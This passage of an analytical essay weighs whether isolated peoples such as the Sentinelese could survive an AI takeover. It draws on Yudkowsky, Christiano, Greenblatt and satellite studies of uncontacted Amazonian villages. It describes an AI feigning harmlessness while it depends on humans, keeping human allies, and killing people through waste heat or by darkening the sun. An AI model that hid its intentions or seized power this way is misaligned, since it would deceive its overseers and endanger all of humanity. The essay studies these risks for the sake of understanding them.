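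Agent-5 also needs the human economy at first. Its young robot industry grows faster by buying goods from humans and taking over their factories and equipment. According to another footnote, this advantage is huge in the beginning, but it shrinks as the robots make more of what they need and their needs outgrow what humans could supply. By 2029, robots and humans trade only in a few niche industries, such as collecting old equipment for scrap.

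The Sentinelese have nothing to sell to a robot factory and can't shut one down, so neither reason applies to them directly. They would still benefit while the AI was pretending to be harmless, because killing an isolated tribe would gain it nothing and, if discovered, would reveal its intentions to billions of people. India would probably also keep sending out its patrol boats while the AI worked through existing governments, as Agent-5 does.

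An AI with human allies would have a similar reason to be careful. The RAND team thought that an AI would need people's help to cause extinction, and would have to hide what it was doing from them. Officers and officials willing to help an AI seize power, perhaps in return for a share of it, might refuse to help it kill whole peoples, and some might warn others. An AI that wanted to keep such allies would avoid needless killing, at least until robots could do their jobs.

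Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an already powerful AI from attacking. He has in mind a world where people have good defences against disease and the AI does not control all the local authorities that run those defences. He calls his arguments speculative.

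If an AI attacked humanity and left survivors, they might threaten it. A missile crew could retaliate, and a city of engineers could build another AI. A hundred people with bows could do neither, so the prospect of their survival would not deter the AI from attacking. They would be safer if the AI decided not to attack the cities, but only for as long as it feared the people there.

### How much satellites already show

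An AI might also never notice a community. The Sentinelese would not go unnoticed, because any system trained on public text would already know about them. Small groups in very large forests are more likely to be missed. Walker and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 50 isolated societies remain in Amazonia, most of them small.

Anthropologists have been finding such groups in satellite images for over a decade. Walker, Hamilton and Groth (2014), in *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia*, examined images of five villages near the Brazil-Peru border and could measure the gardens and thatched houses. A year later, *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* gave precise locations for 28 communities. The researchers followed up news stories and government reports, looked for clearings in the forest, and then bought 50-centimetre-resolution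 images to confirm that people lived there.

In *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, Walker and Hamilton (2019) used a computer to help search for these villages. They gave it data on 25 uncontacted and 500 contacted villages, including how much forest people had cleared and how far away the nearest electric lights were. When they tested it on each village after training it on all the others, it correctly identified every uncontacted village and 98% of the contacted ones.

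They then used it to search the forest within 100 kilometres of known uncontacted villages, in squares two kilometres across. After they removed the smallest clearings, which were mostly natural, 20 candidates remained. They obtained sharp images of eight, of which five were natural clearings and three were village sites the team had not known about. One of these, in Colombia, had a longhouse and fresh clearings, and the other two were abandoned. Three out of eight is a much lower success rate than the test suggested, partly because the team had not trained the program to recognise landslides and fallen trees.

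Moving away did not hide people for long either. A Yanomami group in Brazil left its village in late 2014, and for a year and a half nobody outside knew where it had gone. The government's indigenous agency feared a disaster because gold miners had invaded much of the surrounding area. Satellite fire alerts then revealed the group's new location, and a detailed image from May 2016 showed large gardens and a communal house with 17 sections, one more than before.

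The method works much less well on people who do not clear land. The Mashco Piro, who are nomadic hunter-gatherers, are nearly impossible to track by satellite, according to Walker and colleagues. The same study describes a village in Peru with probably fewer than 50 people. They cleared about three hectares in 2016 and 2017, and for the next five years the satellites recorded no clearings or fires that could locate them. They may have died, moved away or changed how they lived, and the images cannot show which.

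A few academics did all this, with students helping to look through some of the pictures. An AI could examine every image of the forest as carefully as Walker's team examined eight, and it could send machines beneath the trees. The Amazon rainforest covers about 5.5 million square kilometres, or roughly 1.4 million squares the size of those Walker and Hamilton searched. In *AI 2027*, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, making one for every square would take about six weeks. Each could carry a heat camera and a microphone, and even the Mashco Piro would find it hard to avoid them all.

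Whether survivors stayed hidden would depend mostly on whether the AI looked. Even if it had no interest in finding people, it would probably survey the forest for minerals, water or places to build, and would come across the survivors as it did.

### Why being overlooked is weak protection

Engineers with computers have the most reason to hide from an AI, because they might build a rival. They are also easy to find, since their generators give off heat and their radios emit signals. Forest nomads are the best at hiding, but an AI would have the least reason to pursue them.

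Staying hidden also has a drawback, because a government cannot keep loggers away from a village it does not know exists. The anthropologists Walker and Hamilton were looking for villages so that governments could protect them, and they describe knowing the villages' locations as essential to this. When they found the missing Yanomami, they told the indigenous agency and the Yanomami's own association.

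An AI that cared slightly about people might route a mine around a village or leave a river clean for those downstream, but only if it knew they were there. If it had overlooked them, it could destroy their forest without meaning to harm anyone. An indifferent AI would do the same damage whether or not it had noticed them.

People already harm isolated groups without looking for them. By 2023, the nearest illegal gold mine was 15 kilometres from the Yanomami group's latest home, and Walker and colleagues cite reports of violent encounters in which members of the group died. In Ecuador, oil spills threaten uncontacted groups by polluting rivers, which can carry the oil far from the well.

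Most remote peoples would therefore probably be safer if an AI that cared slightly about humans knew they existed. But it might not leave them as they were. If it found a village in the path of its factories, it could decide that the easiest way to save the villagers was to move them. It would not move people it never found, but they would have to live with whatever its factories did to the air, the rivers and the sunlight.

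## What industrial expansion would do to heat, air and sunlight

The faster an AI's industry doubled in size, the sooner it would make a remote community's home unlivable. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts). An industry that started at that level would use 640 terawatts after five doublings and about 20,000 after ten. Most of the damage would come in the last few doublings, so a community could see little change for years before its home quickly became unlivable.

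### How fast the industry could double

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. At that rate, it doubles every 35 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that growth is this slow because workers are scarce, and there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff. If AIs and robots could do all the work, an economy could grow as fast as its machines could build more machines. Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what about 400 industries buy from each other to estimate that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output roughly every year.

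The series *The AI Industrial Explosion* extends this calculation to include obstacles that would slow growth. With factories running around the clock, output doubles in about eleven months. Costlier mining and fuel, and the time needed to put up buildings, lengthen that to about fourteen months. If people also consumed a good part of the output, doubling would take a little over two years, but an AI that had taken over would not need to let them. The first doublings would be slower because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

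Better technology could make growth much faster. A later post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes cheap solar panels designed to last only one year, since an industry growing that fast would soon have more new panels than old ones. Such a system, including its factories and power lines, could double in ten days to a month. That limit applies only to energy, and the post allows that robots and computer chips might take longer to make. One reader of the series commented that they had expected chips to be the main bottleneck, but on reflection thought chips would probably not prevent fairly fast growth. Another reader objected to *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, arguing that solar-powered factories could not copy themselves as quickly as the essay suggested.

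Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and that by then someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, far too few to overheat the planet. If he is wrong and those tasks still need humans, the islanders are much safer than his headline figure implies.

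A year is a reasonable guess for the doubling time if an AI uses present methods, and a month is near the fast end of what these calculations support. Both figures are estimates for a kind of economy that nobody has seen.

### Land and water

Land could run short first, because solar panels seem to be the quickest way to expand the power supply. In the solar calculation, panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times humanity's present energy use. The industry would reach that output after a little more than eight doublings. The panels and their wiring would need about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known resources total only 1.5 billion. The AI would have to use another metal for much of the wiring or leave some land without panels.

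Distance gives remote communities some protection. If factories use the power on the spot, a solar system with batteries takes about four days to generate the energy used to build it. If the power has to travel 3,000 kilometres, this takes 28 days, mainly because the lines need so much metal. An AI would therefore have good reason to cover the land around its factories before running a cable to a distant island. North Sentinel Island is also only one part in 2.5 million of the world's land, so the AI might never use it. But plentiful empty land elsewhere would be unreliable protection, because the final doubling of industry would use up half of it.

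Evaporating fresh water is an easy way to cool machines, but after about seven doublings an industry that used only this method would evaporate as much water as all the world's rivers carry to the sea. It would presumably switch to seawater before then. A forest people living downstream of its factories could lose their river quite early, whereas the Sentinelese depend on rain that falls on their own island. Warm water from a cooling plant would harm the islanders only if the plant stood near their lagoon.

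### Waste heat

Winds and ocean currents spread waste heat around the planet, including to remote places. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed out in the 1960s that if energy use kept growing at its current rate, human waste heat would rival the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

The amount of heat the Earth radiates into space rises with the fourth power of its temperature, counted in kelvins (K) from absolute zero. A rise of 1 K is the same as a rise of 1°C. At present the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount. If waste heat adds a fraction *q* to what it absorbs, the planet warms until it radiates that much more:

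new temperature = old temperature × (1 + *q*)^¼

The Earth's surface averages 288 K, or 15°C. Waste heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight would be 12,000 terawatts, about 600 times humanity's present energy use and a little over nine doublings away. The formula then gives a warming of about 7 K, or 6 K if one starts from 255 K, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space. Today's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre and warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree.

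Balbi and Lingam apply this formula to three levels of warming that could make a planet like ours unfit for life. The table shows how soon waste heat would cause each level of warming, starting from today's energy use.

| Warming | What might happen | Doublings | At 2% growth a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of ecosystems worldwide | 9 | 315 years | 9 years | 9 months |
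| 12 K | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 10 | 350 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 42 K | The planet begins to lose its water to space | 12 | 420 years | 12 years | 1 year |

The last level comes only three doublings after the first. For the same reason, errors in the formula change the dates less than one might expect. Balbi and Lingam found that it gave 0.36 K of warming in a case where detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K, so its estimates may be somewhat low. It also leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect about 3 K of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds roughly 4 watts per square metre. Industrial heat equal to a tenth of absorbed sunlight would add 24 watts per square metre, so at the same rate it would warm the planet by about 18 K. That would bring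 the dates in the table forward by only one or two doublings. An industry that produced a tenth as much heat for the same output would delay the dates by a little over three doublings.

The sea would delay the warming because its surface layer has to heat up too. By a rough calculation, the delay would be about a year if industry doubled every year and about four months if it doubled every month.

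People would start to die in large numbers near the second level. Heat danger is usually measured by wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which shows how far sweating can cool a body. Above a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats and dies within hours. On a humid 30°C day on North Sentinel, the wet-bulb temperature is probably about 27°C, so another 8 K would make such a day deadly. The tropics tend to warm a little less than the world as a whole, so this would probably take 10 to 12 K of global warming.

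The islanders' food supply would fail long before the heat killed anyone directly. The UN's climate panel expects warming of 2°C above pre-industrial levels to destroy nearly all warm-water coral reefs, and the world has already warmed by more than half that much. Five or six doublings could cause the remaining warming.

Distance gives some protection at first, since waste heat is strongest near the machines that produce it, as it already is in large cities. By the ninth or tenth doubling, a community's distance from the equator would matter more than its distance from the machines. The crew of an Antarctic station could walk outside in air 12 K warmer than today's, but they would no longer receive food by ship.

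The heat would also depend on the source of power. Most of the sunlight a solar panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that even in the ideal case, this is about 30% of the heat from a nuclear or coal plant of the same power. The monthly doubling time also assumes solar power. The series sets nuclear fission aside because large power stations take a long time to build, and regards fusion as speculative. The last column of the table therefore combines the fastest growth with the power sources that add the most heat, which seems unlikely. With nuclear plants, the economy might double every 17 months and reach the 12 K level in about 14 years, not counting the slow start.

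Fuel could also be a problem. At 12,000 terawatts, the world's known uranium deposits would last less than two years, even in reactors that used nearly all of the uranium. To heat the planet this much, an AI would have to extract uranium from seawater, make fusion work, burn fossil fuels or beam solar power down from space. A superintelligence could probably manage at least one of these.

### Boiling the oceans

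Writers on this subject, including Greenblatt, often speak of an AI boiling the oceans. The oceans contain about 1.4 billion billion tonnes of water, and heating and evaporating it all would take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a thousand years. Even an industry that gave off heat at the same rate would need centuries to do it.

Killing people would take far less energy than boiling the oceans. Heating the top 70 metres of the sea by 12 K would take about four months' worth of absorbed sunlight, one three-thousandth of the energy needed to boil away the whole ocean. Talk of boiling oceans is misleading if it suggests that humans would be safe until the sea boiled. It also makes the danger sound more remote than it is, since someone who finds boiling oceans absurd might still find ten doublings of industry plausible.

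### Fuel and air

Soares's argument that an AI could burn the forests for fuel depends partly on a figure he gave from memory, that living matter stores ten days' worth of sunlight per square metre. This is about right for land on average, but too low for a tropical forest like North Sentinel's, which may store a month's worth. All living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, or two days of the sunlight that the whole planet absorbs. Nearly all of this matter is on land, so an average square metre of land stores about nine days' worth of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

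How much an AI would want the energy in living matter depends on how large its industry had become. At humanity's present rate of energy use, the living world would supply about thirty years of power. If that rate doubled nine times, the same supply would last around three weeks, and a complete Dyson swarm could collect that much energy in a fraction of a millisecond. Living matter would therefore be most valuable to an AI early on, but coal would be a better choice then. The fossil fuels that companies could profitably extract today contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, nearly twice as much as all living things, and coal is drier and more concentrated than wood. The whole forest on North Sentinel would power today's world for about half an hour, and collecting it would require ships.

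A completely indifferent AI might eventually burn every forest, as Soares argues, but it would probably use up easier fuels before it burned a distant forest. By that time, heat might already have killed the people living there.

Burning coal, oil and gas would change the air everywhere. By the series' figures, known deposits of all grades contain at least 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon. If an AI burned it all and the gas stayed in the air, the air would hold about nine times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. That would warm the planet by nearly 10 K, at the usual rate of 3 K per doubling. The sea and plants would absorb some of the gas, but they would have little time to do so if the industry grew quickly. An industry that doubled every year and ran only on these fuels would exhaust the deposits in about eight doublings. By then its waste heat would have added another 3 K before feedbacks.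 Binder notes that the effect on the climate limits how much coal and gas an economy can burn, but this would restrain an AI only if it cared about the climate.

People could still breathe the air. Burning all that carbon would use up only about 2% of the oxygen, and submarine crews already live for months with similar levels of carbon dioxide. The danger would come from the warming, which would affect even remote communities because carbon dioxide spreads around the world within a year or two. Those communities would escape most of the soot and acid fumes, which fall out of the air within days or weeks.

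An AI might also cool the planet for the sake of its own machines. Balbi and Lingam mention spreading reflective particles in the air and putting sunshades in space. Either could offset the waste heat by blocking an equal amount of sunlight. At nine doublings this would mean blocking about a tenth of the light, which most plants could tolerate. After twelve or thirteen doublings, the waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, so keeping the temperature where it is would require blocking all of that light. Shading would therefore give people at most three or four more doublings. An AI that relied on solar panels on the ground would also have a reason not to shade the planet.

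### Darkness

The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs, so an industry that kept growing would eventually have good reason to build a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out in *Eternity in six hours* how quickly it could build one by taking Mercury apart for materials.

Their scheme starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. Each new collector sends power back to Mercury, so the machines can launch rock faster. They assume that the system turns a third of the sunlight it catches into useful power, a tenth of this power goes into launching rock, and each load takes five years to become a working collector. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

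The Earth would darken only later. When the last of Mercury's material was launched, nearly all of it would still have to be made into collectors, and the swarm would be blocking less than 1% of the Sun's light. The final collectors would start operating in about year 36. A rough calculation from the same assumptions suggests that the Earth would lose about 5% of its sunlight three years before that, 14% two years before and 37% one year before. This assumes that the collectors did not shade one another and that the AI left no gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach the Earth.

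The darkness would reach every place on Earth. Once plants and plankton stopped growing, the Sentinelese would run out of fish, game and fruit within months. A polar crew would be used to dark winters but would survive only as long as its supplies lasted.

Soares also expects the Earth to freeze, which is less certain. Most of the energy a swarm uses would leave the collectors as infrared radiation. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive almost as much power as before, but as infrared instead of sunlight. A planet that absorbed all of it would settle at around 5°C. The Earth would freeze only if the AI pointed the waste heat away from it or used much of the energy to send things out of the solar system. Plants cannot grow on infrared, so the people would starve whether or not the Earth froze.

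The 31-year estimate also looks too short because of waste heat. Towards the end of the scheme, Mercury's machines would use more than a million times the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If even a hundredth of that power became heat on the planet, Mercury's surface would be about as hot as the Sun's. Armstrong and Sandberg raise the problem of cooling the planet's core as the work proceeds, but they do not limit the speed to allow for it. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also criticises this part of their paper.

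But a swarm might not need all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg allow nearly four kilograms for each square metre of collector, but they expect most of the area to be an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, weighing about eight grams per square metre. With light enough supports, the AI could build the swarm from less than a hundredth of Mercury, or from asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they have more surface area relative to their mass. Darkness within a few decades therefore remains possible, though it could easily take centuries.

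An AI would take apart the Earth last, if at all. Lifting a kilogram of rock free of the Earth takes about 63 megajoules, compared with nine on Mercury and almost none on a small asteroid. Taking apart the whole planet would require about a week of the Sun's total output, but the same heat problem would make the work take a very long time. By then, remoteness would not protect the islanders, and they could not support themselves without sunlight or solid ground, so they would need an AI to look after them.

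### If the industry left early or stopped growing

Balbi and Lingam give two ways for a technological society to avoid overheating its planet. It can stop increasing its energy use or move its industry into space, where it can radiate heat from a much larger area.

If an AI's industry stopped growing after five doublings, the planet would warm by less than half a degree before counting climate feedbacks. Remote peoples would lose some reefs and rivers but could otherwise live much as they do now. The same would be true for a long time if growth were slow, since at 1% a year dangerous heat would be more than six centuries away. A community that nobody is protecting would therefore fare best if the AI expanded slowly or stopped once it had enough.

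Moving into space early is more plausible for an AI that wants to grow. Solar panels in Earth orbit receive about seven times as much sunlight as the same area of North Sentinel, and in well-chosen orbits they need no batteries for the night. According to the newsletter article *Intelligence Is Eating The World*, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia and Amazon are already putting resources into data centres in space. An AI also would not have to build a huge industry on Earth first. Armstrong and Sandberg's square kilometre of panels would supply about three gigawatts, roughly as much as three large nuclear reactors. If the AI could get the first self-copying machines to Mercury or an asteroid, most of its later growth could happen there.

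Even so, an indifferent AI would have little reason to leave the Earth alone in the meantime. The planet's existing mines, ports, power lines and factories would give its industry a valuable head start. Its machines would also tolerate more heat than people can. Computer chips routinely run at 60°C or more, so a warming that killed the islanders would at most make the chips slightly harder to cool. If the AI kept building on Earth until the heat impaired its own equipment, it would stop far too late to save the islanders.

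If the AI moved nearly everything into space at once, the islanders would avoid the heat, but the swarm might be finished sooner. They could have a normal sky for thirty years, with almost no sign of the construction near the Sun, and then lose nearly all their daylight over the next five or six years.

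## What sparing people would cost and when a system would pay

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap so that light still reached the Earth. Whether it would bother depends on how much it would lose by doing so and how much it cared about the people below. It helps to express both as shares of everything the system has or expects to have. If *c* is the share it would lose by sparing people, and *w* is the largest share it would give up to keep them alive, it spares them when

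*w* > *c*

For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero, so it would spare people only if it gave up nothing by doing so or gained some benefit. For an AI that cares slightly, *w* might be a billionth. It would then spare people if *c* were a tenth of a billionth, but not if *c* were ten billionths.

### The billionaire's $77

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), by Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is large. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and answers people who expect a superintelligence to be harmless, who often argue that an AI with a whole solar system available would have no use for the Earth. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light (about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). The same share of the French businessman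 Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault's wealth alone would not lead him to give a stranger that amount.

The fraction follows from two lengths. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of 6,370 kilometres. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is about 150 million kilometres. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

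π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ / 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

One reader of *The Sun is big* estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the share that the Earth would need. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault spends his money on things he wants. If he spent $77 on every possible thing, he would run out of money after little more than two billion of them, and there are far more than that. The size of the solar system makes *c* small but does not raise *w*.

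Another reader objected that people would only be asking to keep what they already have, and that a rich man would grant this more readily than a request for money. That is probably true of Arnault, but it applies to an AI only if the AI thinks about other people's belongings somewhat as he does.

Yudkowsky's argument seems sound for an indifferent AI. But an AI with a *w* of one billionth could let the Earth keep its sunlight using less than half its budget. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare the resources. Keeping every human body running takes only about 800 gigawatts, so such an AI would not need a large solar system.

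### How large the gap would have to be

The figure of half a billionth is too low for the simplest kind of gap, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. Suppose the collectors form a single shell at three-tenths of the Earth's distance from the Sun. For the Earth to get its normal light, someone standing on it must be able to see the Sun's whole disc through the gap. The lines of sight to the edge of the Sun cross the shell seven-tenths of the way there, so the gap needs about seven-tenths of the Sun's radius, or 490,000 kilometres. The shell's own radius is 45 million kilometres, so the gap takes up this share of it:

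(4.9 × 10⁸ / 9.0 × 10¹⁰)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 65,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. At that level, Arnault would be giving up $5 million, and an AI with a *w* of one billionth would refuse.

Because the Earth also moves, keeping its sunlight unblocked throughout its orbit would require a clear ring around the shell, taking up about 1% of it. Ordinary orbiting collectors could not keep that ring clear anyway, since every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. Each collector could instead turn edge-on while it passed between the Earth and the Sun, for about six hours at most. That would bring the share of sunlight lost back down to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

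The AI could recover nearly all of this loss. The light from the gap would be about 6.5 million kilometres wide by the time it reached the Earth's distance, and the Earth would catch only a tiny fraction of it. More collectors, placed well outside the Moon's orbit, could catch most of the rest. The loss would then fall towards Yudkowsky's figure, plus whatever resources the extra collectors required. Alternatively, the AI could leave no gap and light the Earth with lamps. If a third of the sunlight it caught became useful power, and half of that became lamplight, the lamps would use just under three billionths of the Sun's output.

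A gap would not be enough by itself, because the swarm's infrared could bring the Earth about as much power as sunlight does now. With sunlight coming through the gap as well, the planet would absorb more than twice as much power as it does today and warm by more than 50 K. To prevent that, the AI would have to point its waste heat elsewhere or shield the Earth with a screen that has a hole for the sunlight. A screen 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth would need about the same area as the gap.

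*On Eating the Sun* raises the possibility that an AI would want the Sun's mass as well as its light. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the energy in a piece of matter, nearly all of it in the form of mass, limits how much computing that matter can do. A star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light during its life. An AI that could use the rest would have good reason to take the Sun apart. A gap in the collectors would then no longer bring sunlight to the Earth, but lamps could still light it. With the same losses as before, lighting the Earth for five billion years would use about a trillionth of the Sun's mass.

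### Why delay costs more than sunlight

All these amounts are fractions of the Sun's resources. From here, an AI could reach about 20 billion galaxies containing at least a billion trillion stars. If it spread that far, leaving people the whole Sun would barely reduce its resources. Starting late would be a greater loss, because it could never make up the lost time.

The universe is expanding faster and faster, so some galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year. Light leaving now can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years of us, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable galaxies lost each year is about 3 in 16.5 billion, or roughly one in five billion. These figures assume that the standard account of dark energy is right. Probes travelling at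 a fixed fraction of the speed of light would reach fewer galaxies but lose about the same share each year.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 2 trillion | less than a hundredth |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | a quarter |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| Five years | 1 in a billion | 15 |

By coincidence, an AI that never left the solar system would lose about the same share by waiting a year, because the Sun has about five billion years left to shine.

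Christiano and Greenblatt both think that an AI would mainly lose time by keeping people alive. An AI that developed as fast as it could would wreck the climate, so to avoid killing people it would have to slow down or stop for a while. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He added that on views like Yudkowsky's, which he finds implausible, it would be hours or days. He put the total gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so it would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually have.

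Keeping the whole Earth in good condition would delay an AI longer. Greenblatt still expects the AI to give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually get, and told a reader that the delay would be under three years and probably under one. The delay depends on how fast industry can grow in space. Suppose an AI stopped after five doublings on Earth to keep the planet livable, and made the next seven in space, where each took twice as long. It would fall behind by seven of the Earth's doubling times. If industry on Earth doubled every month, the delay would be seven months, well within Greenblatt's estimate. If it doubled every year, the delay would be seven years, and the AI would give up a little over a billionth of those resources.

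A patient AI might also have its own reasons to wait. If another year of engineering made its probes even one part in five billion faster, it would reach more galaxies by launching them a year later.

These tiny shares are still large amounts. A quarter of a galaxy is something like a hundred billion stars. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI might care slightly about people and still prefer the stars. If it valued our survival as much as one extra star, it would refuse to wait a month, and would refuse even if the universe were a billion times smaller. A reader of *The Sun is big* made a similar point about an AI willing to pay one dollar for your survival. A dollar might be enough while air and food were still freely available. Once the AI's industry had destroyed them, you would die because manufacturing replacements would cost more than a dollar.

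Greenblatt answered that he uses "slight care" to mean being willing to give up a small share, however much that share is worth. He thinks such care is fairly natural, and points out that even people who try to maximise the total good probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This standard is still more demanding than the word "slight" suggests, since an AI with a *w* of one billionth would give up fifteen galaxies for us.

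### What a small motive would buy

Greenblatt ranks three ways of saving people by how much of the AI's resources they would take. Uploading would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less, followed by shelters and then preserving Earth. An AI with a *w* of a trillionth could justify a wait of less than two days. It might save the Sentinelese by uploading them all, which would leave nobody on the island.

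He later suggested that the gap between uploads and shelters might be smaller than this implies, with shelters setting the AI back anywhere from about as much as uploads to a thousand times as much. In both cases the AI would have to find everyone and bring them in, and its main loss would be the time this took. Running the shelters afterwards would take almost no resources. He imagines the AI growing at full speed until it can build shelters, pausing while it gathers people, and then resuming its growth.

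A polar crew would probably adapt to this best, because they already live indoors, eat food from elsewhere and go outside in special clothing. A farming community might be able to keep some of its crops and animals in a large enough shelter. For the Sentinelese, machines would land on their beach and take them away, and they would lose the island and the isolation they have defended with arrows.

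An AI that cared how the North Sentinel islanders lived, and not just whether they survived, could put a cooled dome over their island. This would be a middle option between building them a shelter and preserving the planet. The island covers about one part in eight million of the Earth's surface, so a dome would take far less work than keeping the whole planet cool. The islanders could still hunt boar and collect honey. They would also need part of the lagoon under the dome, and turtles that cross the ocean to lay their eggs there would stop coming.

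Whether they could count on even that much depends on how the AI divided its concern. A *w* of one billionth would justify five years of delay. If the AI divided that equally among eight billion people, the share for 200 Sentinelese would be about four seconds. Even that short a delay could help them. An AI that put a ten-millionth of its industry into some task for a year would delay everything else by about three seconds. After ten doublings, a ten-millionth would be two gigawatts, which might be enough to air-condition the island under a roof that let in only visible light. But the reef would die after five or six doublings, when two gigawatts would be sixteen to thirty times as large a share of the AI's power.

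The islanders would therefore do much better if the AI preserved the Earth for everyone's sake, because preserving it for so few people alone would be hard to justify.

### Impatience

A month's delay matters little to the AI only if it is very patient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of the value of all it hoped to gain, fifty million times as much as it would lose in distant galaxies. Greenblatt thinks slight motives would no longer be enough if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of only a few thousandths of one percent a year would exceed that limit. Companies typically use rates of several percent.

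He adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over. If a takeover took years, much of its value to them would have faded by the time they won, so they might prefer to accept a deal from humans straight away. This is convincing for an AI that discounts the future heavily, but much less so for one that discounts it by 0.01% a year. Such an AI would lose only a thousandth of the prize's value during a ten-year takeover, so it would still have plenty of reason to seize power. It would have very little patience for gathering people up afterwards, because even a month's wait would lose it about eight parts in a million.

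An AI might also have to give up a lot to spare people if it wanted the Earth in particular. Christiano mentions one that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre. Such an AI would not accept 20 billion other galaxies as a substitute.

### AIs racing one another

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Going a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it can give one of them a much larger share of the total, and it might decide who wins a war.

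Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size, and both double every month. If one stops for a month so that people can reach shelters, the other will be twice its size, and its share of their combined industry will fall from a half to a third. If it paused for a single day, it would lose about 1% of what it would otherwise have had, while an AI without rivals would lose about half a trillionth. A motive that could easily save everyone if an AI had no rivals would therefore be far too weak if it were racing one.

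The two AIs could avoid this by stopping together. Their shares would stay the same, and each would lose only the sixty-billionth that any AI loses by waiting a month. Only one of them would need to care about people, since it could offer the other slightly more than that loss in return for waiting. But each would need a way to check that the other had stopped, because an AI that could hide a few factories would have a strong reason to cheat. Greenblatt lists a failure to coordinate in an industrial race as one reason slight motives to spare people might not save anyone.

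Soares does not particularly expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree because they differ on how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is easy, one AI wins quickly and, with no rivals left, can be patient again.

For the islanders, much would depend on how long the race lasted. After about nine doublings of industry, waste heat would reach the level at which ecosystems might collapse. If industry doubled every month, a race that ended within weeks would leave the climate almost unchanged, provided that neither side used weapons that darkened the sky. A race that lasted a year would include twelve doublings, and no AI could stop to save anyone without falling behind. Remote communities would therefore fare better in the race if Soares is right about how such conflicts go than if Christiano is, although Soares is more pessimistic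 about what the winner would do with them.

### Priorities too small to act on

An AI might be willing to give up the resources needed to spare people and still never do it. Someone at a large company might agree that saving a bird's nest on a warehouse roof is worth a dollar of the company's money, but if it is nobody's job to arrange that, roofers may destroy the nest anyway. Greenblatt thinks that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing very minor aims that need very few resources and are unlike the rest of what they do. Finding out what to do and getting someone to do it takes more resources than the task itself.

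He thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely in an AI, partly because an AI already building on a huge scale could more easily take on small extra tasks. The amount of energy available supports his view. A billionth of the Sun's output is 380,000 terawatts, about 19,000 times what humanity uses now. A system that set aside that much power for people could give every village on Earth a staff of superintelligent planners.

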